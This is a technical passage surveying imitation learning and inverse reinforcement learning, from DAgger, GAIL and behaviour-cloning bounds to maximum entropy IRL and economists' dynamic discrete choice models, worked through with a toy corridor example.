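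DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a kart-racing game, using labels from a person, and at playing Super Mario Bros., using labels from a planning program. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it as a standard method and applies a variant. But DAgger takes a lot of resources because it needs a simulator with a person in the loop, as *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) notes.

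For goal inference, the agent's answers to questions may be more useful than the policy. One question about cell 1 would distinguish an agent that values red at 8 from one that values it at 2, which no number of recordings from cell 3 can do. This only works if the agent can answer, which rules out wild animals and people in old footage.

### Adversarial imitation: rollouts without labels

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) describes a method, GAIL, in which the learner runs its own policy but never queries the expert. GAIL trains two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and an RL algorithm trains the policy using the discriminator's output as the reward. The reward is higher when the discriminator classifies the policy's behaviour as the expert's. The learner collects new rollouts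 in every round.

If a learner in the original corridor steps left from cell 3 and then walks back, its rollout contains "left in cell 3" and "right in cell 2", neither of which appears in the recordings. The discriminator can distinguish these pairs from the recorded ones, and the policy learns to avoid them. The learner's own rollouts show where its mistakes lead, without anyone labelling the states.

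Ho and Ermon derived GAIL by analysing IRL. They showed that inferring a reward and then running RL on it amounts to finding a policy that visits states and takes actions about as often as the expert does. Someone who wants only a policy can therefore match those frequencies directly and skip the reward. In physics simulations, GAIL beat competing methods by a wide margin. *The Past and Present of Imitation Learning* (2020) notes that GAIL needs far fewer expert trajectories but, unlike cloning, requires access to the environment.

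### When cloning escapes the quadratic cost

For years, the $T^2\epsilon$ bound was the usual argument for interactive methods. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning often does better than it suggests. Their analysis concerns cloning with the log loss, which most people already use. Let $n$ be the number of recorded runs, $R$ the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies. Leaving out constants, the older and newer guarantees on how much reward the clone loses are

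$$\text{older: } \frac{R\,T\log|\Pi|}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{newer: } \frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

If the reward for each step is at most 1, then $R = T$, so the possible loss grows with $T^2$ in the older guarantee and with $T$ in the newer one. For runs of 100 steps, the newer guarantee needs about a hundredth as many recordings.

The faulty clone in the long corridor helps explain the difference. It erred on only 1 per cent of steps, but its error was in the starting cell, where every recorded run begins, so it disagreed with every run. The log loss is very large when a policy gives almost no probability to an action that the agent took. Training would therefore favour a clone that goes right in the starting cell, provided that the network can represent such a policy. Accordingly, Foster and colleagues count the runs that contain any disagreement in their proof, rather than the wrong steps.

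This improvement requires that the expert be deterministic, that the candidate policies include the expert's, and that the learner use the same parameters at every time step. If the learner has a separate policy for each time step, the quadratic growth with $T$ returns and DAgger can help. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of recordings a learner needs may grow with $T^2$, even if the learner can ask questions. Foster and colleagues prove that when all three conditions hold, no interactive method can improve on log-loss cloning in general. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the clones worse.

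Later work has examined cases where these conditions fail. In the experiments of *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), cloning got much worse as runs became longer, while DAgger degraded less. The paper attributes this to learners that could not represent the expert's policy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that errors need not compound with such learners if computing time is unlimited, but that efficient algorithms are limited in what they can achieve.

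Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, find that asking the expert compensates for a learner too simple to represent the expert's policy. Their algorithm, OVI, only has to represent the reward the expert would go on to earn after each action, which can be much simpler than the policy. They prove that being able to represent this reward isn't enough for a learner that has only recordings of the expert. In their tests, OVI outperformed cloning and DAgger by the most when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

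Continuous actions, such as steering angles, are a harder case. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a clone's error when it runs can exceed its error on the recordings by a factor exponential in $T$. This can happen even in an environment that damps out disturbances, if the expert and the clone are both smooth and deterministic. The result also applies to offline RL and to IRL without interaction. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions but showed no such growth, so this is a worst case that many tasks will not reach.

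Two remedies do not require querying the expert. One is to record demonstrations that spread widely over the possible states. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain cloning works with such data. The other is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that a policy that picks one action at a time from an earlier state gets the same reduction in compounding error. This suggests that chunking does not work by giving the policy fewer decisions to get wrong.

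*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that a cloned policy with low error on the recordings may still fail when it runs. Anyone judging such a policy should therefore ask which states the recordings cover.

### A copied policy names no goal

Even with a perfect copy of the agent's policy, the observer still does not know the agent's goal. The copy fits every goal that the recorded walks fit, and cloning does not require choosing among them. Foster and colleagues allow the expert to follow any policy, so the method would copy an aimless agent just as accurately.

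The output of GAIL's discriminator looks like a reward, but it measures how closely behaviour resembles the expert's. If training succeeds completely, the discriminator can no longer distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's and gives the same output for both, so the output contains no information about whether the agent prefers blue to red.

A clone can still provide evidence about the agent's goals. If the recordings include runs with the objects swapped, and the state includes their positions, an observer can give the clone new layouts and see which way it turns. This requires no simulator, since the clone only has to choose an action. A clone could also supply the complete policy that some IRL algorithms take as input. But in states that the recordings don't cover, the clone's choices depend on how its network generalizes and may not reflect what the agent would do.

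### Recordings without actions

Most video shows what happened without listing the actions. In the corridor, the actions are easy to recover, because only "right" moves the agent from cell 3 to cell 4. Key presses are much harder to recover from a video of someone playing a computer game.

One solution is to train an inverse dynamics model, which estimates the action from the states before and after it, $P(a \mid s, s')$. Torabi and colleagues let the learner try random actions in its environment to see what each one did. The model trained on this experience then labelled the expert's recordings with actions, and the learner cloned the labelled behaviour. This method needs rollouts, but they can all take place before the learner sees any demonstration.

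Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, replaced the rollouts with a small amount of labelled data. They paid people to play Minecraft while software recorded their keyboard and mouse, and trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of this play. The model identified key presses with 90.6 per cent accuracy and was then used to label about 70,000 hours of internet video, from which the researchers cloned a policy without running the policy. The labelling model needed about a hundredth as much data as a clone to predict actions equally well, because it could use later frames to identify what an action had done, while a clone has to infer what the player intends.

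The clone learned to cut down trees and make simple items, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. After further training with RL, it could make diamond tools. The researchers supplied the rewards for that training, so the result doesn't show that the videos had revealed what their players wanted.

More recent methods learn most of what they need from unlabelled video. *Segment to Focus* (2026) describes the usual procedure. One network compresses the change between two frames into a short code, called a latent action, and another reconstructs the second frame from the first frame and the code. A policy then learns to predict the codes. Finally, a decoder learns from a few labelled trajectories which real action each code stands for. On videos of the corridor, such a system might find two codes, A and B, and need a labelled example to learn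 that A means "right". *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018) used a few interactions with the environment to match codes to actions.

The most recent systems still use action labels. *GeoLAM* (2026) learns its codes only from videos of people, but then trains its robot policy on demonstrations with recorded actions. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) also relies on a small number of labels. An observer who only wants to know the agent's goal can often do without them, since seeing the agent move towards blue is enough without knowing which button or muscle moved it.

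A harder problem is that the code may describe other changes in the video, such as a lamp flickering behind the agent. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) argues that latent actions tend to match the real ones in clean video, but that with such distractions the system needs some action labels from the start. Checking how well the system reconstructs the video won't reveal the problem. *Reconstructing Is Not Acting* (2026) found that a lower reconstruction error does not necessarily mean better latent actions.

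Even perfect video of a single agent may not be enough to separate the agent's actions from the effects of its environment. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) gives the example of a television that changes channel. The video can't show whether someone is using a remote control or the set is faulty. Or suppose an agent in cell 3 moves right 70 per cent of the time and left 30 per cent. It may be choosing at random in those proportions on a firm floor, or always trying to go right on a slippery one.

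Recordings of several agents can help if each recording says which agent it shows and the agents affect what happens next only through their actions. If one agent moves right from cell 3 90 per cent of the time and another does so 20 per cent of the time, the floor can't explain the difference. Schur proves that if the agents behave differently enough, the recordings determine both the effects of the actions and how often each agent chooses them. Only the names of the actions remain unknown, and a few labels can supply those.

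"Differently enough" is a demanding condition. With only two actions, one agent must always choose the first in that state and another must always choose the second. An observer who assumes this would conclude that trying to go right works 90 per cent of the time and trying to go left works 80 per cent of the time. If both agents in fact mix their actions on a firm floor, that conclusion is wrong, but the recordings would look the same.

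## Recovering a reward when the environment can be used

An observer that knows how the environment responds to every action, or can find out by trying actions, can compare what the agent did with what it could have done instead. The main IRL algorithms rely on this comparison but differ in how they make it and how often they have to repeat it.

### Conditions for a policy to be optimal

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the agent's complete policy. A policy is optimal if the agent could never get more reward by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy.

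Take "always go right" in the corridor, with blue worth $b$, red worth $r$ and each step costing $c$. Going right from cell 3 earns $b - 3c$, while stepping left once and then going right earns $b - 5c$. Going right is therefore at least as good if $c \ge 0$, and cells 2, 4 and 5 give the same condition. From cell 1, a step left reaches red and earns $r - c$, while going right earns $b - 5c$. The policy is therefore optimal whenever

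$$c \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad b - r \ge 4c$$

With blue worth 10 and a step cost of 1, the agent that values red at 2 meets both conditions, and the one that values red at 8 fails the second.

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the general form of this result, in which each state has a reward. If the agent takes action $a_1$ in every state, its policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

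$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here $R$ lists the rewards of the states, $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The term $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the value of each state under the agent's policy, so the left-hand side is what the agent would lose by switching to $a$ for one step.

The environment enters through $P_a$, which covers actions the agent never takes. Recordings of an agent that always goes right don't show where a step left from cell 3 would lead, so the observer has to know this already or try that step in the environment.

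A reward of zero everywhere always meets the conditions, because it makes every policy optimal. To exclude it, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that make the agent's action much better than the next best one. They also capped the size of rewards and penalised large ones. The result is a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently. In the corridor, with a cap of 10 on each number and no penalty for size, the program returns 10 for blue, −10 for red and a step cost of 5. These numbers explain the policy, but so do 10, 2 and 1, and only the preference for large gaps favours the more extreme set.

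If the observer has to estimate the dynamics by trying actions, small errors can make a true condition look false. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how many trials are enough to find a reward that makes the policy optimal under the true dynamics. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the number grows as $n^2 \log(nk)$ divided by the square of a margin, which measures how clearly some reward can separate the agent's policy from the alternatives. If the policy can at best tie with an alternative, the margin is zero and no finite number of trials is enough. The full formula also contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, which is 100 million when $\gamma$ is 0.99, so it is more useful for understanding how the difficulty grows than for deciding how many trials to run.

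### Matching features

For observers who have only trajectories, Ng and Russell proposed searching for a reward under which the agent does better than a growing list of other policies. After each change to the reward, their algorithm uses RL to find the best policy for the new reward and adds that policy to the list.

Abbeel and Ng turned this idea into an algorithm with guarantees. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. In the corridor, the features could be whether the run ends at blue, whether it ends at red, and how many steps it takes. The feature expectations of a policy are the average discounted totals of its features:

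$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

The value of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If two policies have the same feature expectations, they earn the same reward whatever the weights are, so a learner can match the agent's performance without knowing what the agent values. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Average the features over the recordings to estimate the agent's feature expectations.
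2. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
3. Find the weights, of total length at most 1, under which the agent beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. Stop if the margin is small enough.
4. Run RL to find the best policy for those weights.
5. Compute the feature expectations of the new policy and return to step 3.

Steps 2, 4 and 5 need the dynamics or rollouts. Only step 1 uses the recordings, to produce one short list of numbers.

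Ten walks from cell 3 to blue give feature expectations of (1, 0, 3) for blue, red and steps, without discounting. If the first policy is "always go left", its expectations are (0, 1, 3), and the widest margin comes from weights of 0.71 for blue, −0.71 for red and 0 for steps. RL with those weights returns a policy that ends at blue. If the policy goes there directly, its expectations are (1, 0, 3) and the algorithm stops. If it takes extra steps, which these weights don't penalize, the next round gives steps a negative weight. Either way, the learner learns the right behaviour from cell 3, but its weights are very different from the agent's 10, 8 and −1.

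Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of recordings needed depends on the number of features and not on the number of states. With $k$ features, a permitted loss of $\epsilon$ and a permitted chance of failure $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

For 64 features, a loss of at most a tenth of the largest possible total reward and a 5 per cent chance of failure, this comes to about 100,000 recordings. In their experiment on a 128 × 128 grid with 64 features, a few recordings were enough to come close to the expert's performance.

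One of the authors also drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced all five. Its weight for collisions was −0.077 for the style that avoided other cars, 0.234 for the one that tried to hit them, and 0.009 for the one that kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars. The learned weights generally made sense, although the theory doesn't guarantee that they will. For each style, a person chose the final policy after looking at the policies from 30 rounds.

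### Maximum entropy and its gradient

Feature matching has trouble with inconsistent agents. If eight of ten runs end at blue and two at red, no single deterministic policy matches the average, and many mixtures of policies may do so. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose among them using entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Of all the distributions over paths that match the observed features, they took the one with the highest entropy, because it adds no preference that the features don't require. When the dynamics are deterministic, it has the form

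$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $\zeta$ is a path, $f_\zeta$ its feature totals, $\theta$ the reward weights, and $Z(\theta)$ the sum of $e^{\theta \cdot f}$ over all possible paths. Paths with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a path $e$ times, or about 2.7 times, as probable.

The program then looks for the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. It does so by moving the weights repeatedly in the direction of the gradient, which is the observed feature average minus the one the model expects:

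$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

Suppose eight of ten corridor runs end at blue, and the only possible paths are the two direct ones from cell 3. Both take three steps, so the step penalty cancels out. One feature is then enough, equal to 1 if the run ends at blue and 0 if it ends at red. Its weight $\theta$ is how much more the agent values blue than red. The model's expected share of runs ending at blue is $e^\theta/(e^\theta + 1)$.

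At $\theta = 0$ that share is 0.5, so the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A step of size 1 raises $\theta$ to 0.3, which raises the expected share to 0.574.

| Updates made | θ | Expected share at blue | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.226 |
| 2 | 0.526 | 0.628 | 0.172 |
| 10 | 1.213 | 0.771 | 0.029 |
| Limit | 1.386 | 0.8 | 0 |

The fit is exact at $\theta = \ln 4$, or about 1.39, where the path to blue is four times as probable as the path to red.

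The program needs to compute the observed share of 0.8 only once, but it must recompute the expected share for every row of the table because that share depends on $\theta$. When the dynamics are known, Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected share by planning. A backward pass from the end states computes the probability of each action in each state, and a forward pass from the start computes how often the agent would visit each state.

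An observer who doesn't know the dynamics can estimate the expected share by running the current policy many times and counting. The noise in this estimate matters more as the fit improves, because the gradient shrinks much faster than the standard error. With 100 rollouts, the standard error is 0.05 at the start, when the gradient is 0.3. At $\theta = 1.3$, the standard error is still 0.04 but the gradient is only 0.014, so the observer needs far more rollouts to tell whether to raise or lower $\theta$.

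The dynamics can also change the conclusion. Suppose all ten runs end at blue. If the way to red is open, the gradient at $\theta = 0$ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which indicates a preference for blue. The gradient stays positive however large $\theta$ becomes, so the estimate grows without limit unless the observer penalises large weights. If a wall blocks the way to red, the model predicts that every run will end at blue whatever $\theta$ is, so the gradient is always zero.

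### Drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS recordings from 25 taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles. For a problem like this, access to the environment only requires a good map. Theirs covered the roads around Pittsburgh, with more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 possible transitions between them.

The features were 22 properties of a route, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. To save time, the researchers considered only a fixed set of reasonably good routes, much as the corridor example allows only the direct paths. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403, giving it each trip's start and destination. On average, its predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4 per cent for the fastest route. An earlier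 margin-based IRL method reached 75.3 per cent. The improvement over always predicting the fastest route is modest, probably because taxi drivers often take that route.

Unlike a driver following roads, an agent on a slippery floor doesn't fully control its path. Ziebart and colleagues handled such random dynamics with an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how this can go wrong. A slippery action leads to more possible outcomes than a safe one, so maximising the entropy of whole paths makes the model favour it even when it earns no more reward. Someone who fits the model to an agent that avoids a slippery patch may then wrongly conclude that the agent dislikes whatever lies beyond it.

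The later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what it knew when it made them. When the dynamics are not random, it is the same as the earlier version. Gleave and Toyer call the causal version the most popular formulation of IRL.

### Sampling in large problems

The model has to sum over two paths in the corridor, but a robot arm can follow infinitely many paths, and often nobody has its dynamics in a usable form. Gleave and Toyer present guided cost learning and adversarial IRL as approximations for such cases.

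Guided cost learning uses importance sampling, which reuses rollouts from one policy to estimate averages under another distribution. If a sampling policy produces path $\zeta_j$ with probability $q(\zeta_j)$, the estimate of the expected features is

$$\frac{\sum_j w_j f_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_j}}{q(\zeta_j)}$$

For example, a policy that takes each direct path in the corridor half the time might produce 50 rollouts to blue and 50 to red. To find the expected share to blue at $\theta = 0.3$, the program weights each rollout to blue by $e^{0.3} = 1.35$ relative to each rollout to red. This gives 67.5/117.5 = 0.574, as before, without new rollouts.

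This works badly if the sampling policy rarely takes the paths that the current reward favours, because a few sampled paths then receive nearly all the weight. A robot arm moving at random, for example, would almost never put a plate in a rack. Guided cost learning therefore uses RL to improve the sampling policy as the reward changes, so that it keeps producing paths the reward favours.

Adversarial IRL trains a policy against a discriminator, as GAIL does, but builds the policy's own action probabilities into the discriminator:

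$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

When the learner matches the agent, $D$ is 0.5 everywhere, so $f(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Unlike GAIL's output at that point, $f$ still distinguishes good actions from bad ones. If the agent goes right from cell 3 in 80 per cent of runs, $f$ is $\ln 0.8 = -0.22$ for right and $\ln 0.2 = -1.61$ for left. The difference is 1.39, which matches the preference for blue obtained from the gradient. But $f$ measures the long-run advantage of an action, so the method needs further assumptions to separate the reward from the value of the state the action leads to.

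Both methods learn a policy for the current reward with RL in an inner loop and change the reward in an outer loop. To save time, they improve the policy a little in each round instead of solving the whole RL problem again, but they still need new rollouts throughout training.

Arora and Doshi report that the inner loop, which solves the MDP, usually takes up most of the time in each round. That time grows only polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of things a state has to describe. The corridor has seven states when the objects stay put. If each object could be in any of the seven cells, the corridor would have up to 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 states. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* describes IRL as potentially "extremely expensive to run in large domains" for this reason, and its method does not learn a reward.

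### What the extra access gains over copying

In Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment, IRL needed far fewer recordings than methods that copied the expert. The simplest of these repeated the expert's action in any state that appeared in the recordings and moved at random elsewhere, so it did well only once the recordings covered most of the grid. IRL could learn from a few recordings which regions were valuable, then plan a route to them from anywhere.

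However, the comparison favoured IRL, which had the grid's exact dynamics and a program that solved it perfectly. The copying methods had neither, and they were crude enough that a modern network would generalise better to unseen cells. The result shows that knowing the dynamics can replace many recordings, which is useful to someone who has a simulator and few demonstrations.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, help to explain IRL's advantage over behaviour cloning. They prove that behaviour cloning with the log loss is equivalent to a standard form of entropy-based IRL in which the reward for each action is proportional to the log of its probability under some candidate policy. An IRL method that accepts any such reward will therefore learn the same policy as cloning. To do better, the observer has to restrict the rewards, for example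 to weighted sums of a few features, and the restriction has to be roughly right. An observer with no idea what the agent might care about will therefore gain less from IRL.

A fitted reward does not always determine a forecast for new situations either. In the two-path example, both paths have three steps, so fitting $\theta = 1.39$ does not reveal the penalty per step. From cell 1, blue is four steps further away than red. The model predicts that the agent will still go to blue 80 per cent of the time if steps carry no penalty, but only 35 per cent of the time if the penalty is 0.5 per step. Runs from other starting cells, or an assumption about the penalty, would settle which forecast to use.

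### How many recordings and how much exploration

Until recently, observers who could use the environment had weaker guarantees than those who only copied the agent. In earlier results for IRL, the error shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of recorded runs, while Foster and colleagues had already proved a rate of $1/n$ for cloning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a rate of $1/n$ for IRL too, when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes ten times as many runs instead of a hundred times as many.

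Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result applies to both the difference between the agent's and the learner's distributions over trajectories and the squared error in the reward weights. In the corridor, the estimate of 1.39 from ten runs has a standard error of about 0.79, so the data are compatible with almost no preference for blue. With 1,000 runs in the same proportions, the standard error would be 0.079, and its square would be a hundredth as large. They also show that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can in general improve on this rate for the weights when the dynamics are deterministic and the reward model is correct.

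The guarantee holds even if the recordings don't cover every state or no reward in the chosen family fits the agent exactly. In the second case, more recordings shrink only the gap to the best reward in that family, so they can't make up for a missing feature. The analysis also assumes the dynamics are known, so $n$ doesn't include any rollouts needed to learn them.

*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) concerns that other cost. It isn't about IRL, but it bears on an observer who wants to explore once and then test many candidate rewards without returning to the environment. For $S$ states, $A$ actions, runs of $H$ steps and a permitted loss of $\epsilon$, exploration that prepares for every possible reward needs a number of samples of at least the order of

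$$\frac{S^2 A H^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

If the rewards come from a limited set, the main term falls to $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$, ignoring logarithms. With 1,000 states, this is roughly a thousand times smaller. Narrowing down the possible rewards beforehand can therefore reduce the amount of exploration needed as well as the number of recordings.

### Shortening or removing the inner loop

Several methods avoid solving an RL problem for every reward. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) reviews three and finds a drawback in each. One gives a reward of 1 for matching the demonstrations and 0 for anything else, which is easy to optimise but hardly describes what the agent wants. Another, from 2021, learns the long-run value of each action directly and then works out the reward, which can be inaccurate. The third, f-IRL, applies only when the reward depends on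 the state alone, and its single-loop version has no convergence proof.

*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the policy but updates it after each new observation of the agent, without waiting for complete trajectories. This suits an observer that must revise its estimate while the agent is still moving, such as a car tracking another car as it merges.

The outer loop can also take a lot of computation. When IRL treats the policy as the solution to an inner problem, each change to the reward requires working out how the best policy would shift in response, which for a neural network involves a very large matrix. Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that at the inner solution this matrix is proportional to the policy's Fisher information, which measures how sensitive its action probabilities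 are to its parameters. They approximate the matrix from a compressed summary, which saves memory and can save time. The resulting policies were competitive with those of other methods, but the algorithm still has to optimise a policy for each reward.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) removes the alternation between reward and policy altogether. In the maximum entropy model, with reward in suitable units,

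$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the value of the state. Because $V(s)$ is the same for every action, a small change in the action changes $\log \pi$ and $Q$ by the same amount. The method fits a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into actions in stages, to the demonstrations. This network learns how $\log \pi$ changes with the action, and so how $Q$ does. The method can then train each of its components once.

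This technique needs continuous actions. The equivalent in the corridor is to subtract $\ln 0.2$ from $\ln 0.8$, which gives the preference of 1.39 from the recorded counts without a loop. But comparing actions doesn't determine the level of $Q$ in each state. To recover rewards, the observer still has to find $V$ and know which state follows each action.

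## Recovering a reward from recordings alone

Recordings usually show which state followed each action, so they contain information about the dynamics even when the observer can't experiment. The IRL problem itself doesn't require any other access to the dynamics, but the best-known algorithms do. Sun and van der Schaar describe such access as a common assumption of IRL, and this was one reason BIB left IRL out. Economists were estimating preferences from logged decisions more than a decade before Ng and Russell's paper.

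### Logged decisions about bus engines

The economists' models go by the name of dynamic discrete choice. The agent chooses among a limited number of options, and each choice affects the ones that come later. In John Rust's 1987 paper, the agent is the manager of a bus company, who decides in each period whether to replace a bus's engine or keep maintaining it. Maintenance costs more as the mileage rises, while a new engine is expensive but keeps maintenance cheap for a while. Rust estimated these costs from the manager's decisions. In outline, his method works as follows:

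1. Estimate from the log how mileage changes from one period to the next.
2. Guess the costs of maintenance and replacement.
3. Compute the best policy for those costs and the estimated dynamics.
4. Calculate how probable that policy makes the recorded decisions, adjust the costs to make them more probable, and return to step 3.

This method has the same inner loop as the main IRL algorithms, but it gets the dynamics from the log, so the observer never has to run a bus.

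Step 3 is slow when there are many states. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid repeating it, using the fact that in these models

$$\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

If the manager keeps an engine of a certain mileage three times out of four, keeping it must be worth ln 3 ≈ 1.1 more in the long run than replacing it. Rawat and Rust explain that if the reward is a weighted sum of $K$ features, the observer then has to solve only $K + 1$ systems of linear equations, once each.

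The same equation holds in maximum entropy IRL, although the two fields explain it differently. A maximum entropy agent deliberately acts somewhat at random. The economists' agent always takes the best option, but its reward includes something the observer can't see, such as a mechanic's warning about a noisy engine. Economists model these hidden influences as random amounts added to each option's reward. If the amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities take the same exponential form as in maximum entropy IRL. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that, with matching scales, the two models give the same policy and the same distribution over trajectories. We therefore can't determine from recordings of states and actions alone whether an agent is acting at random or has reasons we can't see. Rawat and Rust favour the economists' explanation because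 they see no clear reason for people to care how random their own behaviour is.

### An action with a known reward

Comparing actions does not determine the level of $Q$ in each state. To determine it, economists usually assume that they know the reward of one action in every state, which they call the anchor action.

Suppose that in cells 4 and 5 of the corridor the agent can either step right or give up, which ends the run. The observer assumes that giving up is worth 0. In the recordings, the agent steps right 57.8 per cent of the time from cell 4 and 73.1 per cent of the time from cell 5. Because $Q(s, \text{give up}) = 0$, the maximum entropy model gives

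$$V(s) = -\ln \pi(\text{give up} \mid s)$$

- In cell 5, stepping right is worth ln(0.731/0.269) = 1. That step ends the run, so its reward, including the blue object, is 1.
- The value of being in cell 5 is −ln 0.269 = 1.31.
- In cell 4, stepping right is worth ln(0.578/0.422) = 0.31. The step leads to cell 5, so its own reward is 0.31 − 1.31 = −1.

If every step carries the same penalty, the agent's reward is -1 per step and 2 for blue. The observer inferred this without a simulator, because the recordings show that a step right from cell 4 leads to cell 5.

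Quitting is often a natural anchor. Lee and colleagues (2026), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, estimated what readers get out of each episode of a serialised story by assuming that a reader who quits gets 0. They used the estimates to compare pricing policies and found that making weak episodes free and charging for the most engaging ones would bring in more money.

If the anchor is wrong, the recovered reward can be badly wrong even though it fits the recordings perfectly. Suppose cell 5 has a comfortable chair, so that giving up there is worth 1 to the agent. The agent still values blue at 2 and each step at −1. It now steps right from cell 5 half the time and from cell 4 two-thirds of the time. An observer who doesn't know about the chair, and assumes that giving up is worth 0 everywhere, will conclude that steps and blue are both worth 0. If a shortcut then opens from cell 4 straight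 to blue, this observer will expect the agent to take it 50 per cent of the time, but the agent will actually take it 73 per cent of the time.

### Learning values without learning the dynamics

Rust's method and Hotz and Miller's both require estimating the probability of each next state, which becomes impractical when a state has many variables. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2026) presents GLADIUS, an algorithm that avoids this step. It trains two neural networks using only recorded triples of state, action and next state. One network estimates $Q(s,a)$, and the other estimates $\zeta(s,a)$, the average value of the next state. $\zeta(s,a)$ is a single number for each action in each state, whereas a full model of the dynamics would need a probability for every possible next state.

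The first network's $Q$ values must make the recorded actions probable, as measured by the same log loss that behaviour cloning uses. For the anchor action, $Q$ must also equal the known reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

Random dynamics complicate the second requirement. Suppose an anchor action with a reward of 0 leads half the time to a state worth 1 and half the time to a state worth 3. The correct $Q$, without discounting, is 2. But each recording contains only one next state, so even the correct $Q$ appears to be off by 1 every time. A network trained to shrink this error would distort the values of the two states to bring them closer together. GLADIUS therefore subtracts the part of the squared error that comes from chance:

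$$\left(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\right)^2 - \gamma^2\left(V(s') - \zeta(s,a)\right)^2$$

In the example, $\zeta$ learns the average of 2, both terms come to 1, and the difference is 0, as it should be.

Training alternates between the networks:

1. Draw a batch of recorded triples.
2. Adjust $\zeta$ to predict the value of the recorded next states, holding $Q$ fixed.
3. Adjust $Q$ to reduce the sum of the log loss and the corrected error, holding $\zeta$ fixed.
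4. Repeat, then compute the reward of each action as $Q(s,a) - \gamma\zeta(s,a)$.

When the dynamics are deterministic, the chance term is always zero and $\zeta$ is unnecessary. Kang and colleagues prove that the error in $Q$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of triples, if the network can represent the true values and meets some technical conditions.

To predict the effect of a new incentive, such as a subsidy for engines, an observer can add it to the recovered rewards and run offline RL on the same recordings. Predicting what the agent would do under different dynamics still requires a model of those dynamics. If the observer already knows the general form of the dynamics, a method that uses this knowledge will give more precise estimates than one that ignores it, as Rawat and Rust point out for a related estimator.

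### Tests on simulated buses

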